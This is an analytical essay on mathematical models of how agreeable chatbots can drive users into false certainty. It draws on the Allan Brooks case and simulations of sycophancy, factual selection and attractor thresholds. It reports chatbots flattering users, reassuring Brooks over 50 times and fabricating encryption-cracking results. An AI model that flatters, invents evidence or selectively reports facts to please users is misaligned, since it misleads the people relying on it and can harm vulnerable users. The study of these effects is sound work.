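# What formal models of belief change between users and chatbots can and cannot establish

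## Agreeable chatbots and how belief change is modelled

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge collections of writing and then from people's ratings of their answers. These chatbots tend to agree with their users. In 2025, newspapers began to report on users who had become certain of something false after talking with an agreeable chatbot for weeks. Since early 2026, researchers have been building mathematical models of how this could happen. Can such a model, which only works out the consequences of its builder's assumptions, help determine whether a chatbot's agreement caused a user's certainty?

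### The case of Allan Brooks

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living outside Toronto with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next three weeks he spent some 300 hours talking to it and came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. The New York Times obtained his full transcript, and DT Next republished its report as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT produced more than a million. He had doubts throughout and asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT replied that the work was real. Researchers use the term "delusional spiral" for this kind of growing confidence in a false belief over the course of a conversation.

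Google's Gemini helped Brooks give up the theory, but only the second time he asked about it. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes how he first presented the theory in leading terms, and Gemini replied that if it held up he would be a modern Einstein. Some days later he asked neutrally what the odds were that such a discovery was mistaken, and Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Reporters at the Times also gave Gemini and Claude parts of the original conversation to continue, and both responded much as ChatGPT had. The verdict Brooks got therefore depended heavily on how he asked and on what had come before, as one would expect if the replies were based on what he said rather than on the mathematics.

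The cause is still an open question. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat for the Times, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features" and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant. Brooks disagreed about the cannabis, and his therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks was also sleeping and eating badly, and the friends he sent screenshots to were enthusiastic. ChatGPT went beyond agreement and flattery by fabricating results. When its attempts to crack encryption made little progress, it reported successes that had not happened.

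The blogger Gruber (2025) made a similar objection to the reporting on Eugene Torres, another ChatGPT user. He granted there was plenty of evidence that the answers fed Torres's delusions, but saw none that they caused them. One researcher interviewed for Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* thought that AI could set off a spiral without creating the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions. The disagreement is partly about the word "cause". If it means that Brooks would not have come to believe in his theory in May of that year if the chatbot had been impartial, then the claim is about a conversation that no transcript records, because it never took place.

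### What sycophancy is, and how common

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Agreeing with a user who is right is therefore not sycophantic. Most researchers use the word to describe a pattern in the chatbot's output, without implying the motive a human flatterer would have. They trace this pattern in part to training, because people rate the replies and like to be told they are right.

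Current models all show sycophancy to some degree. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested 102 models, including those behind the leading consumer products in September 2026, with 60 standard requests for advice in which the user leaned one way on a decision. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophantic behaviour in 9% of real conversations in which people sought personal guidance overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

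These numbers measure different things, so they shouldn't be averaged. Conlon and Schwardmann counted arguments. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had an automatic classifier judge whether Claude pushed back, held its position under challenge and kept its praise in proportion. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied moral verdicts. They used Reddit posts in which the forum's voters had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and found that 11 models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

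*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found no consistent definition of sycophancy. It also surveyed 106 experts, 94% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the experts differed considerably over which behaviours qualify. Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model covered by a benchmark that tests whether models give way when the user disputes a fact, but as the least sycophantic covered by another that tests for social validation.

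The simplest way to model sycophancy is as a single number that stays fixed throughout a conversation. The measurements suggest several values for it, but they also give some reason to doubt that it stays fixed. In Anthropic's data, the sycophancy rate was 9% in conversations where the user did not push back and 18% in those where the user did.

### Bayes' rule and log-odds

Many of the models start from Bayes' rule, the standard account of how a reasoner should revise a degree of belief when evidence comes in. Her degree of belief before the evidence is her prior, and her degree of belief afterwards is her posterior. The rule is easiest to use with odds. Someone who is 75% sure of a claim gives it odds of 3 to 1, because she thinks it three times as probable as its denial. Then:

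posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, and the evidence affects the odds only through this ratio. Suppose a user has written a business plan and thinks it is equally likely to be good or bad. She shows it to a reader who praises 60% of good plans and 40% of bad ones, and he praises it. Praise is 1.5 times as likely if the plan is good as if it is bad, so her odds go from 1 to 1 up to 1.5 to 1, and her belief that the plan is good rises from 50% to 60%. If a second reader who praises plans at the same rates, and who has not spoken to the first, also praises it, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 again. The table shows how her belief changes as twelve such readers all praise the plan.

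| Readers who praise the plan | Odds that it is good | Degree of belief | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% | 0.81 |
| 6 | 11.4 to 1 | 92% | 2.43 |
| 11 | 86.5 to 1 | 98.9% | 4.46 |
| 12 | 129.7 to 1 | 99.2% | 4.87 |

The last column gives the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each independent piece of evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Here each word of praise adds 0.41 and each criticism subtracts 0.41. Even odds correspond to 0, a belief of 99% to about 4.6, and a belief of 1% to about −4.6.

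On this scale, a sceptical starting point gives little protection. A user who initially gave her plan one chance in a million would need to be praised 46 times to pass 99%, only about four times as many as the user who began at even odds. If Brooks had started at one in a million and counted each of 50 reassurances as a separate piece of evidence with a ratio of 1.5, Bayes' rule would have put him at 99.8%.

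Counting them that way would have been wrong for two reasons. Evidence adds up like this only if the pieces are independent, meaning that once we know whether the plan is good, one reader's opinion gives no further clue to another's. If eleven of the twelve readers repeated what the first had said, the twelve opinions count as one and the user should stop at 60%. The calculation also needs the right likelihood ratio. A reader who praises every plan is as likely to praise a bad one as a good one, so the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the praise should not change the user's belief. Nor should fifty reassurances from a chatbot that would have given them whether or not the plan was good.

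Bayes' rule doesn't determine which of these descriptions fits the source. The user applies the rule to her own assumptions about how the evidence was produced, and if those assumptions are wrong, she gets a wrong answer even when her calculation is correct. Statisticians call her model misspecified if it leaves out the process that actually produced the evidence.

The rule also offers a way to define sycophancy when nobody knows the right answer. Ye and colleagues describe a proposal by Atwell and colleagues to measure how much further a chatbot moves towards the user's stated view than a Bayesian reasoner with the same evidence would. Some movement is legitimate on this definition, since the user's opinion may itself be evidence. However, it is hard to determine how far the Bayesian reasoner would move.

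### Three families of model

In models of Bayesian learners, the user treats each reply as evidence and updates by Bayes' rule. The main example is the simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026). In models of strategic senders, the chatbot or the company behind it has its own aim and chooses what to reveal, as a prosecutor does before a judge who knows what prosecutors want. In models of opinion dynamics, people repeatedly shift their opinions towards those of others by a fixed rule, such as taking a weighted average, without weighing evidence.

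The choice of model family determines much of what a model can show. A Bayesian learner can discount a flatterer once she recognises one, but a learner who averages opinions can do so only if the modeller writes it into the rule.

### Four kinds of claim

A person who presents such a model may be claiming any of four things, and they need very different support.

The weakest claim is that an outcome is possible, meaning that it can happen under at least one set of assumptions. One worked example is enough to show this, and the twelve readers provide one. Occasionally all twelve will praise a bad plan, and its author, despite reasoning correctly, will be 99.2% sure of something false. With readers like these, this happens to only about one bad plan in 60,000, but that is enough to refute the view that only faulty reasoning can lead to confident error.

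The stronger claim of sufficiency is that a mechanism, given certain background conditions, is enough to bring about the outcome or make it much more likely. Suppose one reader who praises everything replaces the twelve readers, but the user still believes that he judges afresh each time and praises 60% of good plans and 40% of bad ones. After twelve rounds, every user with a bad plan is more than 99% confident that it is good. If she knew that he praises everything, she would stay at 50%. Her false confidence depends on both the flattery and her mistaken belief about it, so a modeller who varies only one of them will identify that one as the cause. When Chandra and colleagues write that sycophancy plays "a causal role", they mean that spirals become more frequent in their simulation as they increase sycophancy. This is a result about sufficiency, although the paper's title reads like a statement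 about the world.

To claim occurrence is to claim that the mechanism operates in people and produces the outcome. No derivation can establish this, because other mechanisms may also be enough to produce it. In Brooks's case, mania, lack of sleep and fabricated test results are all candidates. Establishing occurrence requires comparing people who were exposed to the supposed cause with people who were not. In an experiment with 1,500 participants, Conlon and Schwardmann found that advice from a measurably sycophantic chatbot brought the decisions of people who leaned opposite ways closer together, although 82% of the 249 experts they surveyed had expected it to drive them apart. A more sycophantic version of the chatbot brought decisions together less, so the push that the models describe was present, but something else in the advice outweighed it.

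Last, claims about how many users are affected require a count of cases and a count of the people at risk. The number of cases is uncertain, with published counts ranging from at least 17 reported spirals in Fortune (2025) to the almost 300 that Chandra and colleagues cite. Transcripts alone cannot settle it because they do not show whether the chatbot changed anyone's mind, a limit Anthropic acknowledges in its own data. A simulation does produce a rate, but that rate is only as good as the numbers the modeller put in. If the readers praised 55% of good plans and 45% of bad ones, the user would need praise from 23 readers instead of 12 to become more than 99% confident. Nobody has measured the equivalent percentages for a person talking to a chatbot about the nature of numbers.

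## A rational user who takes agreement as independent evidence

If a user thinks a flatterer judges her plan afresh each time, she will become certain that the plan is good, whatever its quality. Chandra and colleagues simulate users who make this mistake with a chatbot that agrees with whatever opinion they have just voiced. This creates feedback, because the chatbot's earlier replies have influenced that opinion. Some simulated users become certain of the truth and others of a falsehood, although all start from the same belief and reason in the same way.

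### One round of the conversation

The user wants to know whether some claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are safe, but neither she nor the chatbot knows this. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, which she draws at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so in 70% of rounds, and in the other 30% she says that they are dangerous.
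2. The chatbot privately collects k new pieces of evidence. Each piece points towards safety with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it gives the reply that will most raise her belief in the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent the evidence. Otherwise it is impartial, meaning that it picks one of the k pieces at random and reports it correctly.
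4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The paper's example uses two news headlines, so k is 2. One reports that a new study found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other that a child had a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. If the user says she has doubts about the flu shot, an impartial chatbot is equally likely to mention either headline. A sycophantic chatbot mentions the allergic reaction or falsely reports that the study found a link.

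The chatbot selects each reply only to please the user in that round, not to convince her of anything in particular, so if she becomes certain, her certainty is a by-product.

The user in this version naively assumes that every reply is impartial, which means she sets π to 0 in her model of the chatbot. She therefore gives each reply a likelihood ratio of 1.5, like the readers' verdicts on the business plan, and only the difference between the number of replies on each side affects her belief. If she starts at even odds and the falsehood gets twelve more replies than the truth, she becomes more than 99% confident in the falsehood.

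### What the simulation found

Chandra and colleagues started each user at even odds and ran conversations of 100 rounds. They raised π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and simulated 10,000 conversations at each value. They called a spiral catastrophic if the user reached 99% confidence in the falsehood at any point. They say they chose these values arbitrarily, but with plausibility in mind.

Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. The rate was already significantly higher at π = 0.1, and it rose with π to one half at π = 1, where the replies contain no information about the world. The user's first stated opinion then tends to decide which side she ends up on, and if she starts at even odds, that opinion is as likely to be false as true.

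Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, reran the model with 5,000 conversations of 50 rounds at each value of π, counting only users who were above 99% at the end of the conversation. The rate was near zero at π = 0, 44.5% at π = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1. The length of the conversation and the way of counting therefore make little difference when the chatbot is strongly sycophantic.

A chatbot that invents evidence could mislead people even if it did not flatter them. To separate the two effects, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that, with probability π, makes a claim at random without regard to the user's opinion. It caused spirals too, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic one at every π above 0. The difference is easiest to see at π = 1, where every reply is random. The user's log-odds then move up and down with no tendency either way, and the chance that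 the user reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds works out at about 23%, less than half the rate for the sycophant. In the model, then, letting the user's opinion influence the next reply does damage beyond that done by the inventions themselves.

### When false certainty lasts

The simulation counts users who reach 99% but does not show whether they would stay there. Although Chandra and colleagues report no formula for this, their settings are simple enough to work it out by hand.

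A user who is almost certain of the falsehood voices it in nearly every round, so sycophantic replies support it. Only impartial replies, which have probability 1 − π, can favour the truth, and 60% of them do. A reply thus favours the truth with probability 0.6 × (1 − π). If this is above one half, her belief tends to drift back towards the truth. Below one half, it drifts further away, and the falsehood is an attractor, a state that her belief moves towards and returns to after small disturbances. The threshold is π = 1/6, or about 17%, where 0.6 × (1 − π) = 0.5.

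Above this threshold, the user's belief also has a tipping point. If her belief in the truth is b, the next reply favours the truth with probability πb + 0.6(1 − π), which equals one half when b = 0.6 − 0.1/π. Above that value she tends to drift towards the truth, and below it towards the falsehood. The table gives results from the same kind of calculation for users who start at even odds and whose conversations never end.

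| Sycophancy rate π | Tipping point (belief in the truth) | Users who ever reach 99% for the falsehood | Users who stay certain of the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.8% | 0% |
| 0.1 | none | 3.3% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 31% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 47.5% | 44% | 44% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At π = 0.1, about four times as many users pass 99% as with an impartial chatbot, which fits the significant increase in the simulation. Over 100 rounds, both figures are somewhat lower. But all of these users would return to the truth if they kept talking. Below the threshold, a "catastrophic" spiral is temporary, but it is still counted because the measure includes every user who ever passes 99%. At π = 0.2, the count is still nearly twice the number of users who stay deluded. From π = 0.5, the two figures match.

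Even a temporary rise above 99% confidence in a false belief can do harm. Chandra and colleagues chose 99% as a level at which someone might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination appointment. At π = 0.1, a user who has just passed 99% needs about 135 more replies on average to return to even odds, which is longer than the whole simulated conversation.

Published measurements don't settle whether real chatbots are above or below the one-in-six threshold, and so whether the model has a false attractor when applied to them. Chandra and colleagues put π at 50% to 70% as an order-of-magnitude estimate, citing measurements by Fanous and colleagues (2025). Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, take two figures from the same work. The models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases, far above the threshold, but changed a correct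 answer to an incorrect one after the user disagreed in only 14.7%, just below it. Neither figure measures π itself, since a reply chosen to please may also happen to be correct. Anthropic's figures of 9% for personal guidance and 38% for conversations about spirituality also fall on either side of the threshold.

The threshold also depends on how informative honest replies are. If an impartial reply favours the truth with probability θ, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2θ), which is 9% when θ is 0.55 and 33% when θ is 0.75. So when honest evidence is weak, a little flattery is enough to keep a user in a false belief.

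### Evidence from outside the conversation

In the simulation the user learns only from the chatbot. Real users also read, talk to friends and sometimes try things out. The calculation extends easily to this case. Suppose that for each reply the user also makes r independent observations, each as informative as an impartial reply, and reads them correctly. When she is nearly certain of the falsehood, she still drifts away from the truth only if

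π > (1 + r)/6

The threshold rises from 17% to 33% with one outside observation per reply, and to 50% with two. With five or more, the false attractor disappears even if every reply is sycophantic. If 70% of replies are sycophantic, the upper end of Chandra and colleagues' estimate, slightly more than three observations per reply would be enough to remove it.

This effect is large, and the simulation leaves out the assumption that produces it. It suggests that isolation matters about as much as flattery, and it shows how someone could be at risk without any change in the chatbot. Allan Brooks must have received a great many replies from ChatGPT for each independent check of his theory. His friends were not independent in the sense the formula requires, because they were reacting to screenshots of what ChatGPT had told him.

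Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from a different model. In their model, the user's log-odds change continuously, like the position of a ball on a landscape with valleys. Feedback pushes her away from the middle with strength *a*, the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes her and how much she likes flattery. A built-in tendency pulls her back. If she is equally inclined towards the false and the true view, a second valley appears once *a* exceeds a critical value. Strong enough genuine evidence, which in this model reaches her through the sources the chatbot cites, can flatten the false valley.

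The two models agree that there is a critical level of sycophancy and that outside evidence can remove the false attractor. Below that level, impartial replies bring the user to the truth in the model of Chandra and colleagues. In the symmetric version of the model by Ghosh and colleagues, she returns to indecision instead, because of an assumed habit of mind and not because of evidence. The models also differ on what escape requires. In the equation of Ghosh and colleagues, with both inclinations set to 0.5, the steady push needed to remove the false attractor nearly triples when a rises from 1.5 to 2, whereas in the formula above each additional observation raises the threshold by the same sixth. Neither rule comes from data on people, so only the qualitative agreement deserves much confidence.

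### Which opinion the user voices

In each round, the user first voices an opinion at random, in proportion to her belief. If she is 12% confident in a falsehood, she voices it 12% of the time and the truth the other 88%. This step looks harmless because a sycophantic chatbot supports the truth whenever she voices it.

Under this rule, initial doubt protects users very strongly. When the chatbot flatters them every time, only about six in 10,000 users who start by giving the falsehood a 12% chance end up certain of it, compared with half of those who start at even odds. Chandra and colleagues note that a higher prior for the truth lowers the rate of spirals but leaves the pattern between conditions intact. But the reduction is so steep that the model, as it stands, can hardly explain how an initially sceptical user comes to believe something outlandish.

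This result reverses if the user has a pet theory and always talks about it, however much she doubts it. The threshold near certainty is still one in six, but above it there is no longer a tipping point, and every user ends up certain of her theory. Her initial doubt only delays this.

If she instead argues against her own view in half the rounds, whatever that view is, the false attractor disappears at every value of π. The flattery then supports each side half the time, and the sycophant does no more damage than a chatbot that makes things up at random.

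People are probably more like the user with the pet theory. Batista and Griffiths review evidence that people look for cases that would fit their idea if it were true, and that they type one-sided phrases such as "caffeine health risks" into search engines without correcting for the slant. If so, the simulation understates the danger to sceptics. Brooks, however, kept asking for reality checks. If we count those requests as voiced doubts, a chatbot that followed the model's rule would have answered at least some of them with evidence against his theory, but ChatGPT never did. It seems to have been responding to everything he had said over the weeks, not just to his latest message as the simulated chatbot does.

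Another version of the rule connects the simulation to an older model, from *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999). In that model, a person receives honest signals, rather than flattery, about which of two hypotheses is true. When a signal contradicts the hypothesis she currently favours, she unknowingly misreads it as support with probability q. Apart from this error, she follows Bayes' rule. Rabin and Schrag prove that she can remain certain of the wrong hypothesis forever, despite unlimited evidence, if and only if q is greater than 1 − 1/(2θ), where θ is the probability that a signal is correct. For θ = 0.6, that threshold is again one in six. They calculate that 18% of people in the model end up permanently wrong at q = 0.25 and 34% at q = 0.5.

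The thresholds coincide because the two models are nearly the same. If the user always voices the view she currently favours, a chatbot that replaces contrary evidence with agreement at rate π affects her beliefs just as her own misreading of contrary evidence at rate q would. The models differ only at exactly even odds, where Rabin and Schrag's person favours neither view and reads the signal correctly. To tell whether the chatbot or the user distorted the evidence, one would need to examine the chatbot's replies as well as the record of her growing confidence.

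The two distortions can also cross the threshold together when neither would alone. If the chatbot replaces 9% of the contrary evidence and the user misreads 9% of what remains, the combined loss is about 17.2%, just over the threshold.

### Repeated arguments that count as new

The simulated chatbot collects new, independent evidence in every round, which rarely happens in long conversations with real chatbots. A chatbot asked ten times whether a theory is sound may give the same three reasons in different words, and a user who follows Bayes' rule should count each reason once.

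Recognising repeated arguments limits how confident a user can become. Suppose a chatbot has ten different arguments for a falsehood, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and repeats them for 100 rounds. If she starts at even odds and recognises the repetitions, her confidence stops at 98.3%, below the catastrophic level of 99%. If she counts every reply as new evidence, it passes 99% at the twelfth reply. The limit does not protect her from a chatbot that keeps inventing new arguments, as ChatGPT did when it told Brooks that attacks on encryption had succeeded.

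Economists use the term correlation neglect for treating overlapping information, such as several news reports that retell one story, as independent. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports experiments in which many people counted overlapping information twice, with large and systematic differences between people. The assumption that users treat every reply as fresh evidence is therefore realistic for only some users.

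What the chatbot tells a user can also overlap with what she already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a person who treats the AI's signal as independent of her own when it is not, so she mistakes agreement for corroboration. This assumption is harmless if the signals are independent, but becomes a problem as they overlap. Sycophancy is the extreme case, because a reply that merely repeats the user's opinion overlaps with it completely.

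People do not seem to make this mistake in its pure form. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) reports on 315 workers who answered questions alone, then saw an answer from one of two AI assistants before deciding. A model in which workers ignored the overlap entirely fitted their answers badly, with a squared error 141 times that of the best fit. The workers also trusted the AI too little. Those using GPT-4o, the better of the two assistants, scored 85%, while GPT-4o alone scored 88%.

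In the model, this kind of distrust changes the threshold only if the user also has outside evidence. Suppose she gives each reply half the weight it would deserve from an impartial source. With no outside evidence, the threshold stays at one in six, but she needs 23 favourable replies instead of 12 to pass 99%. If she also has one outside observation per reply and gives it full weight, halving the weight of the replies raises the threshold from 33% to 50%. The workers in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* answered separate questions and had no long relationship with the assistant, so their caution may not carry over to someone in her third week of conversation.

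### A chatbot that draws evidence from the user's own hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths define sycophancy differently, and their definition allows an exact proof. In their model, the user has seen initial data d₀ and believes each hypothesis h with probability p(h|d₀). She draws a hypothesis h* in proportion to these beliefs and states it. The chatbot then gives her an example d₁ of the kind she would expect to see if h* were true. She assumes d₁ came from the real world and updates her beliefs.

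The proof asks what she will believe after this exchange on average, over all the hypotheses she might state and all the examples she might receive. Bayes' rule gives her new belief in h as

p(h|d₀, d₁) = p(d₁|h) p(h|d₀) ÷ Σ p(d₁|h′) p(h′|d₀)

where the sum runs over all hypotheses h′. To take the average, we multiply this by the probability of receiving d₁ and add up over all possible examples. But the chatbot produces d₁ from a hypothesis that the user drew from her own beliefs, so the probability of receiving d₁ is the very sum in the denominator. The two cancel, and what remains is p(d₁|h) p(h|d₀), added up over all d₁. The probabilities of all possible examples under h add up to 1, so the result is p(h|d₀), her original belief. The same argument applies to every later round.

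The vaccine example shows this. A user who is 70% sure of the truth states it 70% of the time. The chatbot then gives an example that favours the truth with probability 0.6 if she has stated the truth, and 0.4 if she has stated the falsehood. She therefore sees an example favouring the truth 54% of the time, which raises her confidence to 77.8%. The other 46% of the time, her confidence falls to 60.9%. Her average confidence remains 70%.

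The average belief across users stays the same, but each example moves the individual user's belief, and in the long run she can settle only at certainty one way or the other. If many such users all end at either 0% or 100% and their beliefs still average 70%, then 70% of them must have become certain of the truth and 30% of the falsehood. Each ends up fully confident, but her chance of being right is still the 70% she started with. As Batista and Griffiths put it, she gains certainty without making any progress towards the truth.

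Their argument about the individual keeps her hypothesis h* fixed for the whole conversation, whereas the proof has her draw a new one in each round. Both versions lead to the same result. In each, the chance of a new example, given the earlier ones, equals the chance she would assign to it herself.

Because of this equality, the user cannot tell from the examples that anything is wrong. If she states a falsehood and sticks to it, she sees the same mixture of evidence she would see if it were true, including the usual share of evidence against it, so checking whether the evidence looks too good would not help her.

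The sycophant in Chandra and colleagues' model is cruder, because it always picks the reply that pleases the user most. If the 70% user states the truth, she receives support for it every time instead of 60% of the time. She therefore moves to 77.8% with probability 0.7 and to 60.9% with probability 0.3, so her average belief after one round at π = 1 is about 73%. Honest evidence would raise it only to 71%. Flattery thus raises the average belief in the truth faster than honest evidence does for a user who already leans towards it, but lowers it equally fast for a user who leans the other way.

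The difference between the two sycophants becomes large over a long conversation. A user who starts out 69% confident in the truth has a 69% chance of ending up certain of it if the chatbot samples from her hypothesis. If the chatbot always picks the most pleasing reply, her chance is 90%, and a user who leans just as far towards the falsehood has a 90% chance of ending up certain of the falsehood. Sampling therefore leaves a user's chance of becoming certain of a view equal to her initial confidence in it, while pleasing replies raise that chance for whichever view she already favours. It is an empirical question which sycophant better describes a real chatbot, and Batista and Griffiths went on to test their prediction on people.

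### In what sense the user is ideal

The title of Chandra and colleagues' paper refers to "ideal Bayesians". The naive user is ideal in the sense that she draws exactly the conclusions that the replies support, given her assumptions. She has no wish to be flattered, forgets nothing and doesn't cling to her first impression. But her model of the chatbot is misspecified because it leaves out the process that produces the replies.

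As evidence accumulates, a Bayesian reasoner with a misspecified model generally becomes confident in whichever of her hypotheses comes closest to predicting it, even if none predicts it well. The naive user has only two hypotheses, that vaccines are safe and that they are dangerous, and under both she assumes the chatbot is honest. Even under the hypothesis that vaccines are dangerous, the probability of twenty replies in a row favouring danger is about 1 in 27,000. A sensible person who received those replies would suspect the chatbot, but the naive user can't, because she has given sycophancy a probability of zero and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. It would be fair to call her complete certainty about an untested source a failing, though of a different kind from wishful thinking.

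The mistake can also be partial. In a model by Conlon and Schwardmann, a user expects the AI to slant its advice towards her leaning by some amount and subtracts that amount before she updates. They call her naive if she expects too little slant. Only the slant she fails to subtract pushes her in her own direction. The advice moves two users with opposite leanings further apart only if this remaining slant is more than half the distance between their initial beliefs. If it is less than half, the genuine information they both receive brings them closer together, even if neither expected any slant.

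The naive user's vulnerability doesn't show that ordinary people must be vulnerable too, although Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal users as an upper bound on how robust we can expect humans to be. A person who is wrong about the source may be safer if she updates less than Bayes' rule demands. Someone who ignored the chatbot would reason worse by the naive user's standards but would never spiral. The same is true of a stubborn person who gave little weight to anything a machine told her, provided she had other sources. The upper-bound argument has more force for a user who allows for sycophancy and tries to infer its rate from the replies. Chandra and colleagues also simulate this user, and she spirals far less often.

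## A chatbot that says only true things but chooses which

The simulated chatbot can invent a study whenever no real one supports what the user has said. One remedy is to prevent this, which Chandra and colleagues tried with what they call a factual sycophant. It reports only true facts, but with probability π it picks the one that best supports the opinion the user just voiced.

Restricting the chatbot to true statements might work. If vaccines are safe, most facts about them point towards safety, and the user hears one true fact in each of a hundred rounds. The chatbot can't control which facts it has to choose from or which opinion the user voices, so chance might outweigh its influence.

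### Two headlines to choose from

In the earlier example of the two vaccine headlines, the factual sycophant can mention the child's allergic reaction to a user who says vaccines are dangerous. But if the child had only a sore arm and the study found no link to autism, the chatbot has no true bad news to give her and must report good news. Each headline favours safety with probability 0.6, so both do in 36% of rounds. A chatbot that could lie would make something up in those rounds.

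The user is still naive. Every headline she hears is true, and her only mistake is about why she is hearing it.

Spirals were rarer with the factual sycophant than with either of the chatbots that make things up. But they still became more frequent as π rose, and at π = 0.1 they were already significantly more frequent than with an impartial chatbot. If conversations never end, 1.3% of users who start at even odds reach 99% confidence in the falsehood at π = 0.1, compared with 0.8% for an impartial chatbot and 3.3% for a sycophant that makes things up. At π = 1, 15% of users reach that confidence with the factual sycophant and 50% with the one that makes things up.

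### How the result depends on the number of facts

Chandra and colleagues set k, the number of facts the chatbot finds in each round, to 2 for convenience. When the user is almost certain of the falsehood, a sycophantic reply favours the truth only if all k facts do, which has probability 0.6^k. An impartial reply favours it with probability 0.6. By the same drift argument as before, the falsehood is an attractor if

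π > 0.1 ÷ (0.6 − 0.6^k)

This formula is not in their paper. The values in the table were calculated from it by hand, using the paper's other settings. The last column again assumes that users start at even odds and never stop talking.

| Facts to choose from (k) | Chance that all favour the truth | Sycophancy rate above which the falsehood is an attractor | Users who ever reach 99% for the falsehood at π = 0.5 |
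|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | impossible | 0.8% |
| 2 | 36% | 42% | 6% |
| 3 | 22% | 26% | 14% |
| 5 | 8% | 19% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 17% | 30% |
| no limit | 0% | 17% (one in six) | 31% |

A factual sycophant with only one fact to report has nothing to select, so it is honest, but with ten facts it is almost as dangerous as a chatbot that makes things up. Chandra and colleagues write that their qualitative results do not depend strongly on the settings. Flattery does do some harm whenever the number of facts, k, is at least 2, but the amount of harm at π = 0.5 differs fivefold between k = 2 and k = 10. We therefore can't use the simulation to estimate how much a ban on false statements would help.

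In a real conversation, k is roughly the number of independent true facts bearing on the claim that the chatbot could mention next. For vaccine safety, k is very large because there are thousands of studies and news reports. When the question is whether a particular attack on an encryption system has worked, k is close to 1, so a truthful ChatGPT would have had to tell Allan Brooks that its attempts had failed. Truthfulness therefore protects users more when a single check can settle the question than when the evidence is extensive and mixed.

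The model also supplies new facts in every round, whereas a real record is finite. But even a fairly short record can be enough to mislead a reader. Suppose it contains 30 independent facts of the model's usual strength, 18 favouring the truth and 12 the falsehood. A reader who starts at even odds and sees all 30 ends up 92% sure of the truth. One who sees only the 12, and takes them for a random sample, ends up 99.2% sure of the falsehood.

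### Neutral questions and requests for the other side

The simulated user voices an opinion in every round, but people looking something up often don't. For *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked 768 people for search terms on topics such as caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy. A research assistant judged that 9% to 34% of the terms leaned one way, depending on the topic. The terms tended to lean the same way as people's beliefs, but only weakly (correlations of 0.13 to 0.24).

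A neutral question gives a sycophantic chatbot no opinion to support. Suppose the chatbot answers such questions impartially, a third of the user's messages lean towards her view, and π is 0.7 for those messages. The effective sycophancy rate is then about 23%, which is too low to produce a false attractor if k is 2 or 3, but high enough if k is 5. This probably underestimates the rate for real chatbots, which also respond to a user's earlier messages.

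One-sided search terms affect people's beliefs. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for one of two opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, the two groups' beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of their terms. The difference disappeared when the researchers secretly showed everyone the same results, so it came from the results, not the wording. Answers from ChatGPT 3.5 had a similar effect, even though they acknowledged the opposing view. In another experiment, 52% of students who had searched for caffeine's benefits took home a caffeinated drink rather than a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

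Participants in these experiments were assigned their search terms, however. When people chose their own, the slant of the terms accounted for only about 7% of the link between their beliefs before and after the search. People do search narrowly, but other factors explained most of the persistence of beliefs in that experiment.

A user who is nearly certain of the falsehood can also sometimes ask for the case against it, which the chatbot then treats as the view to support. With two facts and π = 0.5, asking in slightly more than one round in twelve removes the false attractor. At π = 1, she has to ask in about 30% of rounds, or about half of rounds if the chatbot has many facts to choose from.

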